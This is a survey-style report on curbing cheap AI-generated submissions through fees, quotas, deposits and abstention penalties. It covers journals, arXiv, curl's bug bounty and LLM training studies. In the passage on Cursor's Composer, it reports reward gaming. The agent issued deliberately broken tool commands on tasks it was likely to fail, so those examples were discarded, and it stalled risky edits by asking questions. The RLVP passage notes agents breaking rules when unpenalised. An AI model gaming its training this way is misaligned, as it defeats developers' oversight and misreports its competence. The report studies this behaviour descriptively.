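The difference between the two charges matters most for submissions that the gate nearly always rejects. A rejected submission does no downstream harm, so a charge for harm never applies to it, however many hours reviewers spend on it. If a model can write a report for a few cents and each report has a 1% chance of a $1,000 award, each is worth $10 on average, so sending in hundreds is profitable.

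A charge for harm also gives an agent no reason to withhold work that is correct but pointless. In *Certification under Cheap Generation*, Bichler and Gopal (2026) distinguish flawed submissions from valid but marginal ones. Automated checks can catch many of the flawed ones, but the marginal ones pass, and an expert has to spend time deciding that they are not worth accepting. For example, a patch that tidies code nobody uses breaks nothing, so the agent would not be charged for it.

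### Submission fees at journals

Academic journals have the same problem, and some already charge for submission. Fourie (2026), in *The Price of Submission*, found that 113 (22.6%) of the 500 highest-ranked economics journals that take unsolicited papers charge a fee. The share is 68% among the top 50 and 2% among the bottom 50. The median fee is $143.

In Fourie's model, a long wait for a decision deters submissions, as a fee does. Authors may send a paper to only one journal at a time, so a journal that takes a year to decide discourages papers with little chance of acceptance even if it charges nothing. A slow journal can therefore keep its queue short with a smaller fee than a fast one needs. An agent that sends different patches to hundreds of projects at once loses little by waiting, so slow review would probably deter it less than it deters an economist submitting a paper.

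A fee can shorten one journal's queue without reducing refereeing overall. Authors usually send a rejected paper to the next journal down. If half of them do so after each rejection, and there are five journals to try, the average paper is submitted 1.94 times. If they all do, a paper that nobody accepts is submitted five times. When a fee at the top journal only leads authors to start one step lower, the lower journal's referees do the work instead. Fourie concludes that a fee reduces total refereeing only if some authors give up, try fewer journals, or move to journals that ask for fewer reports per paper.

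A patch for one project is rarely useful to another, so a submission fee should mostly reduce the total number of patches rather than send them elsewhere. A research paper or a piece of freelance writing can be offered to someone else, so a fee charged by one journal or buyer may just send more submissions to others.

If a journal collects its fee only from accepted papers, an author who loses nothing by waiting will submit anything with some chance of acceptance. In the patch example, taking 6.4 points from each accepted patch cuts the reward to 3.6, but every patch is still worth submitting. Fourie also warns against refunding the fee when an editor rejects a paper without sending it to referees, because authors would then face different expected prices, with the lowest for those who most expect such a rejection.

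Even a well-timed fee selects the papers whose authors most want to submit them. Those are the best papers only if authors who are more eager to submit also tend to have better work. Similarly, a fee for agents may favour owners with money.

### When a quota does better than a fee

Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, works out when that worry is serious enough to prefer a quota. In the model, each author has *M* papers and may submit *K* of them under the quota. The alternative is a fee that produces the same total number of submissions. Let *d* be the share of their own papers that an author holds back because of the fee, and *θ* the author's general level of quality. If quality varies evenly among each author's papers, the quota gives reviewers papers at least as good on average when

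variance of *d* + 2 × covariance of *θ* and *d* ≥ *K*(*M* − *K*) / (*M*²(*M* + 1))

The variance is large when authors react very differently to the same fee. The covariance is positive when the fee holds back a larger share of the papers by stronger authors than of those by weaker authors.

With ten papers per author and a quota of two, if all authors are equally good and react to the fee in the same way, the left side is zero and the fee gives the higher average quality, 0.90 against 0.86 for the quota on a scale from 0 to 1. This is because an author with four excellent papers can submit all four under the fee. But if authors' sensitivity to the fee has a standard deviation of more than about 15% of its average, the quota gives the higher average quality. The difference in sensitivity between a well-funded laboratory and a student is surely larger than that.

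The fee does worse as papers get easier to write, because it has to rise to limit the number of submissions. Suppose half the authors are twice as sensitive to the fee as the rest, every author has eight papers, and reviewers have room for an average of two per author. At the fee that holds submissions to that total, the more sensitive half submits nothing and the others submit four papers each. Average quality is then 0.75, compared with 0.83 under the quota.

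Another advantage of a quota is that authors only need to know which of their papers are best. Lawford cites a survey at a computer science conference where the median author expected a 70% chance of acceptance, although only about 25% of papers were accepted. Authors this overconfident will pay a fee to submit papers they should withhold. But when authors at another conference ranked their own papers, the rankings predicted later citations better than the reviewers' scores did. If agents are also better at ranking their patches than at judging each one, quotas will suit them too.

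The weakness of a quota is that one person can open many accounts. Someone who runs a hundred copies of an agent under a hundred accounts gets a hundred quotas, whereas a fee of 6.4 points per patch adds up to the same amount however many accounts submit the patches.

### arXiv's cap

The largest recent quota is at arXiv, an open repository where researchers post papers, usually before journal review. It received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Since October 1, 2026, it has limited each person to two submissions a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools, and said that September's papers had generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

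In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October has an extra day, and submissions per day rose only 1%, from about 1,345 to 1,360. They might have risen faster without the cap, but one month of totals isn't enough to tell.

The rule applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large collaborations can avoid the limit by having different co-authors submit, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expected. Rejected papers count towards the limit, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026). If they didn't, authors would have less reason to choose carefully what to submit, because a rejection would use up none of their allowance.

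Some journals have closed the co-author loophole. Lawford reports that from January 2027 the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* will limit every listed author to three submissions a year, with no more than two rejections by an editor alone. The second limit penalizes weak submissions more than strong ones, as a deposit does. *California Management Review* already had caps, found them insufficient, and added a fee in September 2026.

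### When reviewing is the bottleneck

Most of these schemes are meant to protect a fixed supply of reviewing, but that supply may shrink as submissions get worse. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, models an editor who cannot see how good researchers are but can see how ambitious their papers look. Ambition is a useful signal as long as weaker researchers find it hard to fake. When AI makes it easy to fake, the editor has to demand still more ambitious papers to tell stronger researchers from weaker ones, and those papers take longer to check. Past a certain point, making papers even easier to write stops adding to the amount of verified knowledge and may reduce it, even if the editor responds as well as possible. Reviewers also volunteer less time as the papers they see become less worth checking.

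Achim's remedies include better checking tools and a fee that depends on a paper's scope. In a version of the model with two types of researcher, such a fee can restore the result the editor would get by seeing quality directly, if papers are easy enough to produce. This resembles charging more for patches to billing code than for patches to logging code.

Bichler and Gopal describe another harm, which would be very hard to charge to anyone. In their model, an acceptance is worth less to its recipient when more of the accepted work is junk. If junk builds up, good authors gain less from taking part, so some leave, and the share of junk rises further. Participation can hold steady for a while and then suddenly collapse. No single bad paper causes the collapse, so nobody could trace it to one author, but a fee on all submissions could still keep some of the junk out. Both models explain how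 a flood could do lasting damage, but neither uses evidence from an actual fee or shows that a fee of any particular size would prevent the damage.

### Security reports to curl

The best-documented surge of AI submissions outside publishing was at curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates in *The pressure* that it has perhaps thirty billion installations. From 2019 the project ran a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. It paid roughly $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one, and 15.4% of the first 477 reports described real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats*.

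By July 2025 that share had fallen to about 5%. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, estimated that about a fifth of the year's reports were "AI slop", text that a model had produced with little or no checking. Three or four people each spent at least half an hour on every report, sometimes up to three hours. Even at the low end of those figures, the team spent about 30 hours for each real vulnerability. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowered the reputation of people who sent bad ones, but they could open new accounts.

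This harm occurred before any report was accepted. The curl team rejected the bad reports, so they never reached curl's users, and a charge for downstream harm would have collected nothing. Stenberg considered a refundable fee but thought it hostile for a project that aims to be open to everyone. He later added that international payments and refund disputes would be a burden, and that a fee would also keep out some people with real findings.

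Instead, curl stopped paying at the end of January 2026 and moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub. The number of reports fell sharply. On March 1, curl went back to HackerOne, still without payments, because GitHub's system lacked features the project needed.

Submissions then surged again. In April, Stenberg (2026) reported in *High-Quality Chaos* that they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, that nearly all were written with AI, and that the share of confirmed vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16%. By May the project was getting more than one report a day.

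It is hard to tell how much the end of the bounty improved the reports. Ending it removed the incentive for people hoping for easy money, but the models also improved in the same few weeks, and curl changed platforms twice. Asked what had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, answered, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend, and it is unlikely that all of those projects had recently stopped paying bounties.

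Money doesn't fully explain the original flood of reports either. Stenberg suspected that bounties did much to attract the bad ones, but Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties, and their report numbers stayed flat or fell slightly while curl's rose. Separating the two causes would require comparing similar projects that stopped paying with ones that kept paying over the same months. The curl case does show that ending payments is not enough to keep volume down once good reports are easy to write.

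The kind of burden has also changed. In November 2026 curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service that it had asked to join. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg counted five real vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 ordinary bugs. Only one of the 45 findings was completely wrong. These findings are close to the valid but marginal submissions that Bichler and Gopal describe, and a deposit lost on false reports would do little to reduce them. A quota or a small fee on every report would reduce them, but might also hold back an important report. The same scanner had earlier found a flaw that could, in rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine.

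The curl project tried the strictest possible quota in July 2026, when it took no vulnerability reports. In *What the bliss taught us*, Stenberg (2026) called the pause possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers could rest and work on other things. He did not yet know whether attackers had gained from it. Since October 26, curl has asked people to report all but the most serious flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help assess them.

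### Deposits and minimum success rates

Bram Cohen, who created BitTorrent, argues in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that people should have to put down a deposit when they submit a bug for a bounty. He suggests that even $100 would probably make a huge difference. People who made an honest mistake would usually get it back.

The amount seems about right for the flood of reports in 2025, judging by curl's old awards, which averaged $1,220. If the sender loses $100 whenever the project rejects a report, a report is worth sending when its chance of success is above 7.6%. The average report would have lost its sender $34 at the 5% success rate of 2025 and gained $98 at the earlier rate of 15%.

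The same deposit is too high for small flaws. With an award of $500, the break-even chance is 17%, so a careful researcher who thought there was a one-in-seven chance of a minor flaw would not report it. Once a project stops paying awards, as curl did, a researcher who pays the deposit risks losing $100 and can gain only credit.

Cohen acknowledges several drawbacks. Deposits go against the open tradition of bug bounties and would upset people. Arguments about who was "earnest" might take so much time that a plain fee would be simpler. Fraudsters could also set up bounties for fake projects full of holes, collect the deposits and never pay an award. Even an honest project would have some incentive to reject reports, since it would keep $100 for each one it turned down. A reader of Cohen's post suggests removing that incentive by giving forfeited deposits to charity. Generous refunds are also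 a problem, because a fluent AI report can look just as earnest as a human one.

Some contests set a minimum success rate, which requires no upfront payment from researchers. A comment under Cohen's post describes the rule at Sherlock, a company that runs contests to find bugs in blockchain programs. To be paid, a researcher must have at least two valid bugs, and more than 20% of their submissions must be valid.

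How much this deters a bad report depends on how close the researcher is to the limit. A researcher with three valid reports out of 14 would lose the whole payout after one more bad report. One with ten valid reports out of 12 could add 37 bad ones and still qualify. A newcomer who submits only one report gets no payout, even if it identifies a serious bug.

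## Penalties in the training reward

A developer can charge an agent for harm by subtracting points from its training score instead of collecting money. In *reinforcement learning*, the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more common and low-scoring ones rarer. Common methods for language models sample several attempts at the same task and compare each score with the group's average. If a wrong output scores lower than no output, training should make the model withhold its output when it is likely to be wrong.

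### The three-outcome reward

The simplest version gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for *abstention* (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know") and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns an average of

*p* − λ(1 − *p*)

which is positive when *p* is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 0.5 when λ is 1 and 0.91 when λ is 10. When λ is 0, answering always pays.

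This is the threshold for proposing a patch in the patch example if the gate is removed. In that case, λ would be 4 and the threshold would be 0.80. Because λ is the net loss on a wrong answer, λ = 4 corresponds to a charge *C* of 5 when the reward is 1 and somebody traces every harm.

### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set λ at 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a main reason models still produce *hallucinations*, or plausible falsehoods. It traces the errors to the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts follow no pattern and appear too rarely to learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

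Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but a test that gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else discourages this. Because a guess might earn the point and "I don't know" can't, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. When DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

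"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which scores coding agents on whether their patches pass a project's unit tests. A coding agent trained towards that score has no reason to withhold a doubtful patch.

Their remedy is to state a *confidence target* *t* in the instructions for each question, along with a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 for a target of 0.5 and 9 for a target of 0.9. They say that the ideal penalty might reflect the likely harm in the real world, but consider this impractical because harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. An examiner can reasonably announce an arbitrary target instead. A charge for downstream harm is harder to set this way, because it is supposed to reflect the size of the harm.

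### Stating the penalty without training on it

*Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) tested the effect of telling already trained models the penalty for a mistake. It covered 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The prompts offered +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 for a mistake, and told the model to maximise its expected score. A control version mentioned no penalty.

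On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, no model abstained in any of about 70,000 answers, although 6% to 36% of the answers were wrong, depending on the model. Models also abstained very rarely on school mathematics problems. They abstained more often on graduate-level science questions. GPT-4o did so on 4.9% of them with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. But at that penalty a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, and GPT-4o was far less accurate than that.

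In one mathematics transcript with a penalty of 5, DeepSeek-V3 reasoned that "I don't know" was the safest reply but still gave a wrong answer. Recognising uncertainty and acting on it seem to be separate skills, and these models had mostly learned the first. All 11 models are at least a year old, so newer ones may respond better to a stated penalty.

### A separate model for each penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues then put the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on logic puzzles in which every character either always lies or always tells the truth. Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With the penalty λ at 1, 2 or 5, it got fewer than 2% wrong and abstained on 5–10% of the easier puzzles and 60–95% of the harder ones. With λ at 20, it abstained on everything.

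The researchers repeated the experiment on competition mathematics with Qwen3.5-4B and on medical questions with Qwen3-1.7B. For each row of the table, they trained a separate model on each subject.

| Penalty λ | Threshold | Mathematics: right | Mathematics: abstained | Mathematics: wrong | Medicine: answered | Medicine: answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 100% | 50.1% |
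| 1 | 0.50 | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 53.8% | 59.3% |
| 2 | 0.67 | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 21.1% | 75.5% |
| 5 | 0.83 | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 7.3% | 87.0% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 0.4% | – |

In mathematics, the first step, a penalty of 1, removes nearly half of the wrong answers and lowers the share of right answers by less than 1 percentage point. The last step, from 5 to 10, lowers the share of right answers by about 19 points and the share of wrong answers by 2.5 points. That trade is worthwhile if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good, but not if it does five times as much.

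For the mathematics models, the exact size of the penalty matters less than having one. If the actual harm from a mistake is 5 points, the models trained with penalties of 1, 2 and 5 all score about 0.56 or 0.57 per problem. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scores 0.52, and the one trained without a penalty scores 0.34. This suggests that a rough estimate of harm may be good enough, at least on tasks where the model is usually right. The medical model was initially right only half the time, and training it with a penalty of 5 led it to leave 93% of questions unanswered.

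The researchers also checked whether the models abstained on the right problems. The unpenalised model got 33.6% right on the 154 mathematics problems on which the λ = 1 model mostly abstained, compared with 88.5% overall, so these were good problems to abstain on. The λ = 10 model abstained on 878 problems, and the unpenalised model got 75.2% of those right. Answering under the larger penalty is justified only at 91% confidence, so abstaining was still the better choice on average. It is harder to defend in some individual cases, such as a logic puzzle that the unpenalised model solved every time but the λ = 10 model abstained on in 72% of its attempts.

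Passing a question to another model when the first abstains can recover some of the withheld answers. The researchers gave each mathematics problem to the λ = 10 model first and passed every abstention to the model with the next lower penalty. This raised the share of right answers to 90.0%, using an average of 1.58 models per problem, but 10.0% of the answers were wrong, almost as many as with no penalty. Without the unpenalised model at the end of the chain, 88.5% were right and 6.9% wrong, about the same as the λ = 1 model alone.

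### Factual questions with a penalty of 1

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the same reward with λ fixed at 1. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets, with and without retrieved documents. Their comparison models got +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else, including abstaining.

When given documents, the Llama comparison model answered 60.3% of the CRAG questions correctly and 39.5% incorrectly. The model trained with three outcomes answered 56.6% correctly and 19.4% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. Its share of right answers was therefore less than 4 points lower, while its share of wrong answers was 20 points lower. The ratio between these two reductions is similar to that for the first step in the mathematics results.

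Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. Rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 set the threshold at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and the models abstained on 15.4%, 24.0% and 33.7% of questions, in the order the theory predicts. The researchers conclude that 0 works best, but they measure performance as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is what training with a reward of 0 maximises. A user harmed more by mistakes might prefer the model trained with a reward of 0.5, which was wrong on only 15.8% of questions.

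The threshold carried over less well to unfamiliar questions. With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only when it is more likely to be right than wrong. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step reasoning questions, wrong answers outnumbered right ones for both models, with and without documents. Llama with documents got 15.0% right and 15.9% wrong. This was far better than before training, when it got 12.5% right and 73.0% wrong, but a model that abstained on every question would have scored slightly higher.

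### How the penalty can vanish

A model trained with a reward that implies the right threshold doesn't always learn that threshold. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, with a confidence threshold τ in each prompt. A correct answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one lost τ, and an abstention earned 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right exceeded τ. This is the earlier reward multiplied by 1 − τ.

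One experiment compared four versions of the training, each run three times from different random seeds. One change enlarged the groups of responses that the algorithm compared. Another showed the model each question at three thresholds instead of one. The third made the reward follow the threshold in the prompt instead of staying fixed at 0.75. None of the changes reliably improved the results. Making the reward follow the threshold raised the average score in two runs and lowered it in the third, and the 99% interval for the overall effect ran from −0.022 to 0.084.

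These inconclusive results come from comparing versions that all had a penalty. With only a threshold in its prompt, the original model answered 79% of the questions and got 43% of those answers wrong. The four trained versions answered between 27% and 46% of the questions and got 22% to 31% of their answers wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, Qwen3-14B scored 0.17 points per question higher when trained with the penalty than when trained to earn 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. As in the other studies, then, a penalty changed behaviour, but these results cast doubt on whether training reliably conveys the size of the penalty.

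Terven and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to how the algorithm compares responses. In a step called *centring*, it subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same question from each response's reward. The algorithm then makes responses with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. The table shows the result for two groups of four responses.

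| Group | Response | Centred reward at τ = 0.65 | Centred reward at τ = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three right, one wrong | Each right answer | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| | Wrong answer | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Two right, one wrong, one abstention | Each right answer | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| | Wrong answer | −0.88 | −0.95 |
| | Abstention | −0.02 | 0.18 |

In the first group, every response is an answer. Raising τ from 0.65 to 0.85 lowers all four rewards and their average by 0.20, so the centred rewards don't change. The model learns to prefer right answers to wrong ones, but not how bad a mistake is. In the second group, the same change lowers each answer's reward by 0.20 but leaves the abstention's reward at 0. Two of the three answers are right, a proportion just above the 0.65 threshold but below 0.85. Training therefore correctly discourages the abstention slightly at 0.65 and encourages it at 0.85.

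Suppose a right answer earns +1 and a wrong answer earns −λ. In a group made up entirely of answers, the penalty doesn't cancel, but it does little to teach the model to abstain. Raising λ from 1 to 9 widens the gap between right and wrong answers from 2 points to 10, so the algorithm pushes harder towards right answers, but the group still contains no abstention to reinforce. A model that almost never abstains at the start of training will produce few groups from which it could learn to abstain.

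The same researchers got better results by leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate *selector* to decide which of its answers to show. Compared with a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence, the selector raised the share of trivia questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%. In the terms used for patches, the selector improves the gate but doesn't charge the proposer. It also didn't solve the problem of unfamiliar questions, since every method scored worse on a second set, NQ-Open, than abstaining on every question would have.

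### One model that follows a stated target

Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive when harm varies by task, as it does between logging and billing patches. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train a single mathematics model to adjust to a penalty stated in its prompt, choosing λ at random from 0 to 10 for each training problem. The model's abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 points across the separately trained models.

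In October 2026, He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, reported a method that works better, and an explanation of why earlier attempts had failed. Many developers train with an algorithm called GRPO, which centres the rewards and then divides them by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely they spread. When a group contains only two different rewards, this division erases their size. If a share ρ of the responses gets the higher reward, the results are always

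√((1 − ρ)/ρ) for the higher and −√(ρ/(1 − ρ)) for the lower.

If three of four responses abstain and one is wrong, the abstentions get 0.58 and the wrong answer gets −1.73, whether the penalty is 0.1 or 10. The size of the penalty affects these scores only when a group includes right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Such groups were rare when the researchers trained this way and became rarer as training went on.

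The first change was to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, a few very large penalties can outweigh everything else the model is learning, since the penalty is 9 at a confidence target of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99. The second change therefore multiplies all the rewards for a target *p* by (1 − *p*)^*b*, which leaves the threshold where it was, and raises *b* gradually from 0 to 1 during training. The penalties are at full strength early on, while the model is learning to tell the targets apart, and shrink later to keep training stable.

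Experiments with a fixed *b* support this explanation. When *b* stayed at 0, the model distinguished the targets early, but its abstention rate swung sharply. When *b* stayed at 1, the model barely distinguished them. Terven and colleagues used the same reward as in this second setting, and their models responded just as weakly. Raising the threshold in the prompt from 0.65 to 0.85 reduced the share of questions answered by only about 2 percentage points. The explanation applies less well to the attempt by Mohamadi and colleagues, because they trained with a variant of GRPO that omits the division. In their case, large penalties may have outweighed small ones.

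He et al. trained two models on mathematics and general-knowledge questions and tested them on eight question sets. As the target accuracy rose from 10% to 90%, the smaller model, with 4 billion parameters, went from abstaining on 19% of questions to abstaining on 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. The same model had learned to adjust its caution on request, although its accuracy was still 9 points below the highest target.

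The larger model, with 30 billion parameters, came much closer to its targets when the researchers pooled all the questions, but on SimpleQA Verified, a test of obscure facts, it missed them by an average of 37 percentage points. When it had to answer every question on that test, it got only 8% right. A penalty can teach a model to act on its estimate of being right, but it helps little where that estimate is badly wrong. Bad estimates probably also explain the poor results on MuSiQue and NQ-Open. If a coding agent had the same weakness, a threshold it learned on familiar projects could fail in a codebase unlike any in its training.

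### From answers to accepted outputs

All of these experiments grade each answer immediately against a known solution. No gate filters answers before the penalty applies, every mistake is detected, and mistakes harm nobody outside the experiment. Abstaining is also harmless, whereas withholding a patch may leave a bug in place. The trained models are small, with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters. The results are good evidence that a penalty can shift a model's threshold for proposing an answer, but they provide little evidence about penalties based on harm discovered later.

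*RLVP* (2026) trains agents with a reward for completing a task and a penalty for breaking rules along the way. In simulated system-administration and customer-service tasks, models trained only on completion broke the rules in nearly every attempt, because breaking them didn't affect the result. With the penalty, nearly every attempt was free of violations and the success rate stayed high. On TerminalBench, a harder set of command-line tasks, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold for Qwen3-4B. That model rarely completed a task under either reward, so these results don't show whether the penalty also discouraged useful work. In both cases a program could check for violations directly, which it can't do for a fault nobody has discovered yet.

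The code editor Cursor has used the three-outcome reward in a commercial feature, Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit for the programmer to accept or reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, illustrates the reward with 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. With these values, a suggestion has a positive expected reward when its chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward is more complicated but follows the same idea. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted roughly as many suggestions as before, and the reduction was almost entirely in suggestions they didn't want.

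Like the deposit in the previous section, this penalty applies when the gate rejects the model's output. A suggestion that the programmer accepts still earns the full 0.75, even if it crashes the program a week later.

According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, Cursor turns users' responses to its coding agent, Composer, into training rewards and can release an updated model as often as every five hours. Compared with the previous version, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often. The developers evaluate the model by whether its edits stay in the code, but don't describe this as part of the reward.

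Composer also found ways around its penalties. The developers originally discarded any training example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. This is the same incentive to escape detection described in the discussion of hidden harm, and here it arose from ordinary training. At another point, the model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. The developers noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

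Most of this feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, but harm from merged patches often takes weeks to appear. At one release every five hours, Cursor could replace its model 144 times in 30 days. By the time the harm appeared, the penalty would apply to the output of a model that had already been replaced. The Composer developers try to train each version on its own recent output, because data from older versions makes training harder and raises the risk of pushing some behaviours too far.

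Slower training rounds could still use late penalties. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes the current use of feedback in coding agents as largely passive and offline, meaning that developers extract it from old logs for the next round of training. They could also record later reverts and bug fixes in those logs.

Undetected harm makes this harder. With a reward of 1 point and a harm of 4, the detection multiplier raises the charge from 5 to 50 if only a tenth of the harms are traced. A few huge penalties among thousands of ordinary rewards made training unstable for He and colleagues. Slow, hidden harms need the largest multipliers, so they may be the hardest to put into a training reward.

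A simulation can shorten the wait. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) describes a way to train Qwen3.8-27B in simulated businesses, where a decision may have effects only much later. The training program replays a business's history up to a chosen morning between day 60 and day 85. It then runs four continuations from that point with the same random events, so any difference in outcome is due to the model's decisions. Training uses four of the businesses, and a sixth stays sealed for evaluation. A simulated software project could similarly rerun three weeks of its customers' invoices with a different patch, which a real project can't do.

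## Penalties stated in the prompt and deductions from a budget

Only the people who train a model can put a penalty in its training reward. An open-source project that merges a bad patch from a commercial coding agent can't change the agent's weights, and most companies that rent a model from its developer can't change that model's weights either. But the people who run an agent can state a penalty in its prompt or deduct from its budget.

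When the weights are fixed, a model's output depends on the text it receives and some randomness. A charge can therefore change the agent's behaviour only if it appears in that text, either as a rule stated in advance or as a message showing a lower balance. The model must also act on this information, and the evidence that models do so is mixed.

### Stated penalties and the decision to abstain

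Mohamadi and colleagues (2025) found that already trained models rarely abstained, even under large stated penalties. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether such models cannot estimate their own uncertainty or do not act on their estimates. Their prompt stated the three-outcome reward from the previous section, with a penalty λ between 0.1 and 100, and asked the model to give its confidence as a number. The minimum confidence that justified answering therefore ranged from 9% to 99%.

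The study tested ten models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemma 3n, Qwen3-Next-Thinking, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without extended reasoning. They answered school mathematics problems, graduate-level science questions, and questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test written by experts.

Raising the penalty did not meaningfully change the models' stated confidence or how often they abstained. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, yet it answered most of the questions at penalties of 10 and above, where answering is justified only with a confidence of at least 91%. Telling the models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

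### The wording of the option to abstain

How a prompt offers abstention can matter far more than the stakes. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 checkpoints (saved stages of training) from four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3. The prompts stated the confidence target *t* proposed by Kalai and colleagues in another form, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *t* for abstaining.

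With *t* at 0.75, the models abstained on an average of 20% of short factual questions. Adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91%. The same line raised abstention from 4% to 54% when the prompt contained no scoring rule. A model that followed the rule would have abstained more when *t* rose from 0.5 to 0.9, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line and 5.5 points without it.

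Some decisions were inconsistent with any fixed level of confidence. A model that declines a question at one threshold should also decline it at every higher one. Without the extra line, one checkpoint broke this rule on 40% of the questions, and the average was 13.5%.

Moon also tested whether the models would follow the threshold if they didn't have to estimate their own confidence. Moon showed a model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give the answer or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers without a stated probability, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 points.

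More capable models may respond more strongly to stated penalties. Moon notes that the four frontier models in the case study by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored worse than a model that always abstained.

Wording can also undo caution a model learned in training. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to abstain according to the stated threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75 it answered only 1% of the questions. When given the instruction "Keep your reply to a few words", it answered at least 93%. A coding agent receives different instructions from every project, so its caution could vary for reasons unrelated to the harm at stake.

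### Enforcing the threshold from outside

If a model can state its confidence but doesn't act on it, a separate program can withhold any answer whose stated confidence is below λ/(1 + λ). Wang and colleagues applied this rule to answers they had already collected. The table shows the results for six of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The researchers divided each score by 1 + λ to make scores comparable across penalties. A model that always abstained would score 0.

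| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with the model's own decisions | Score with the outside rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
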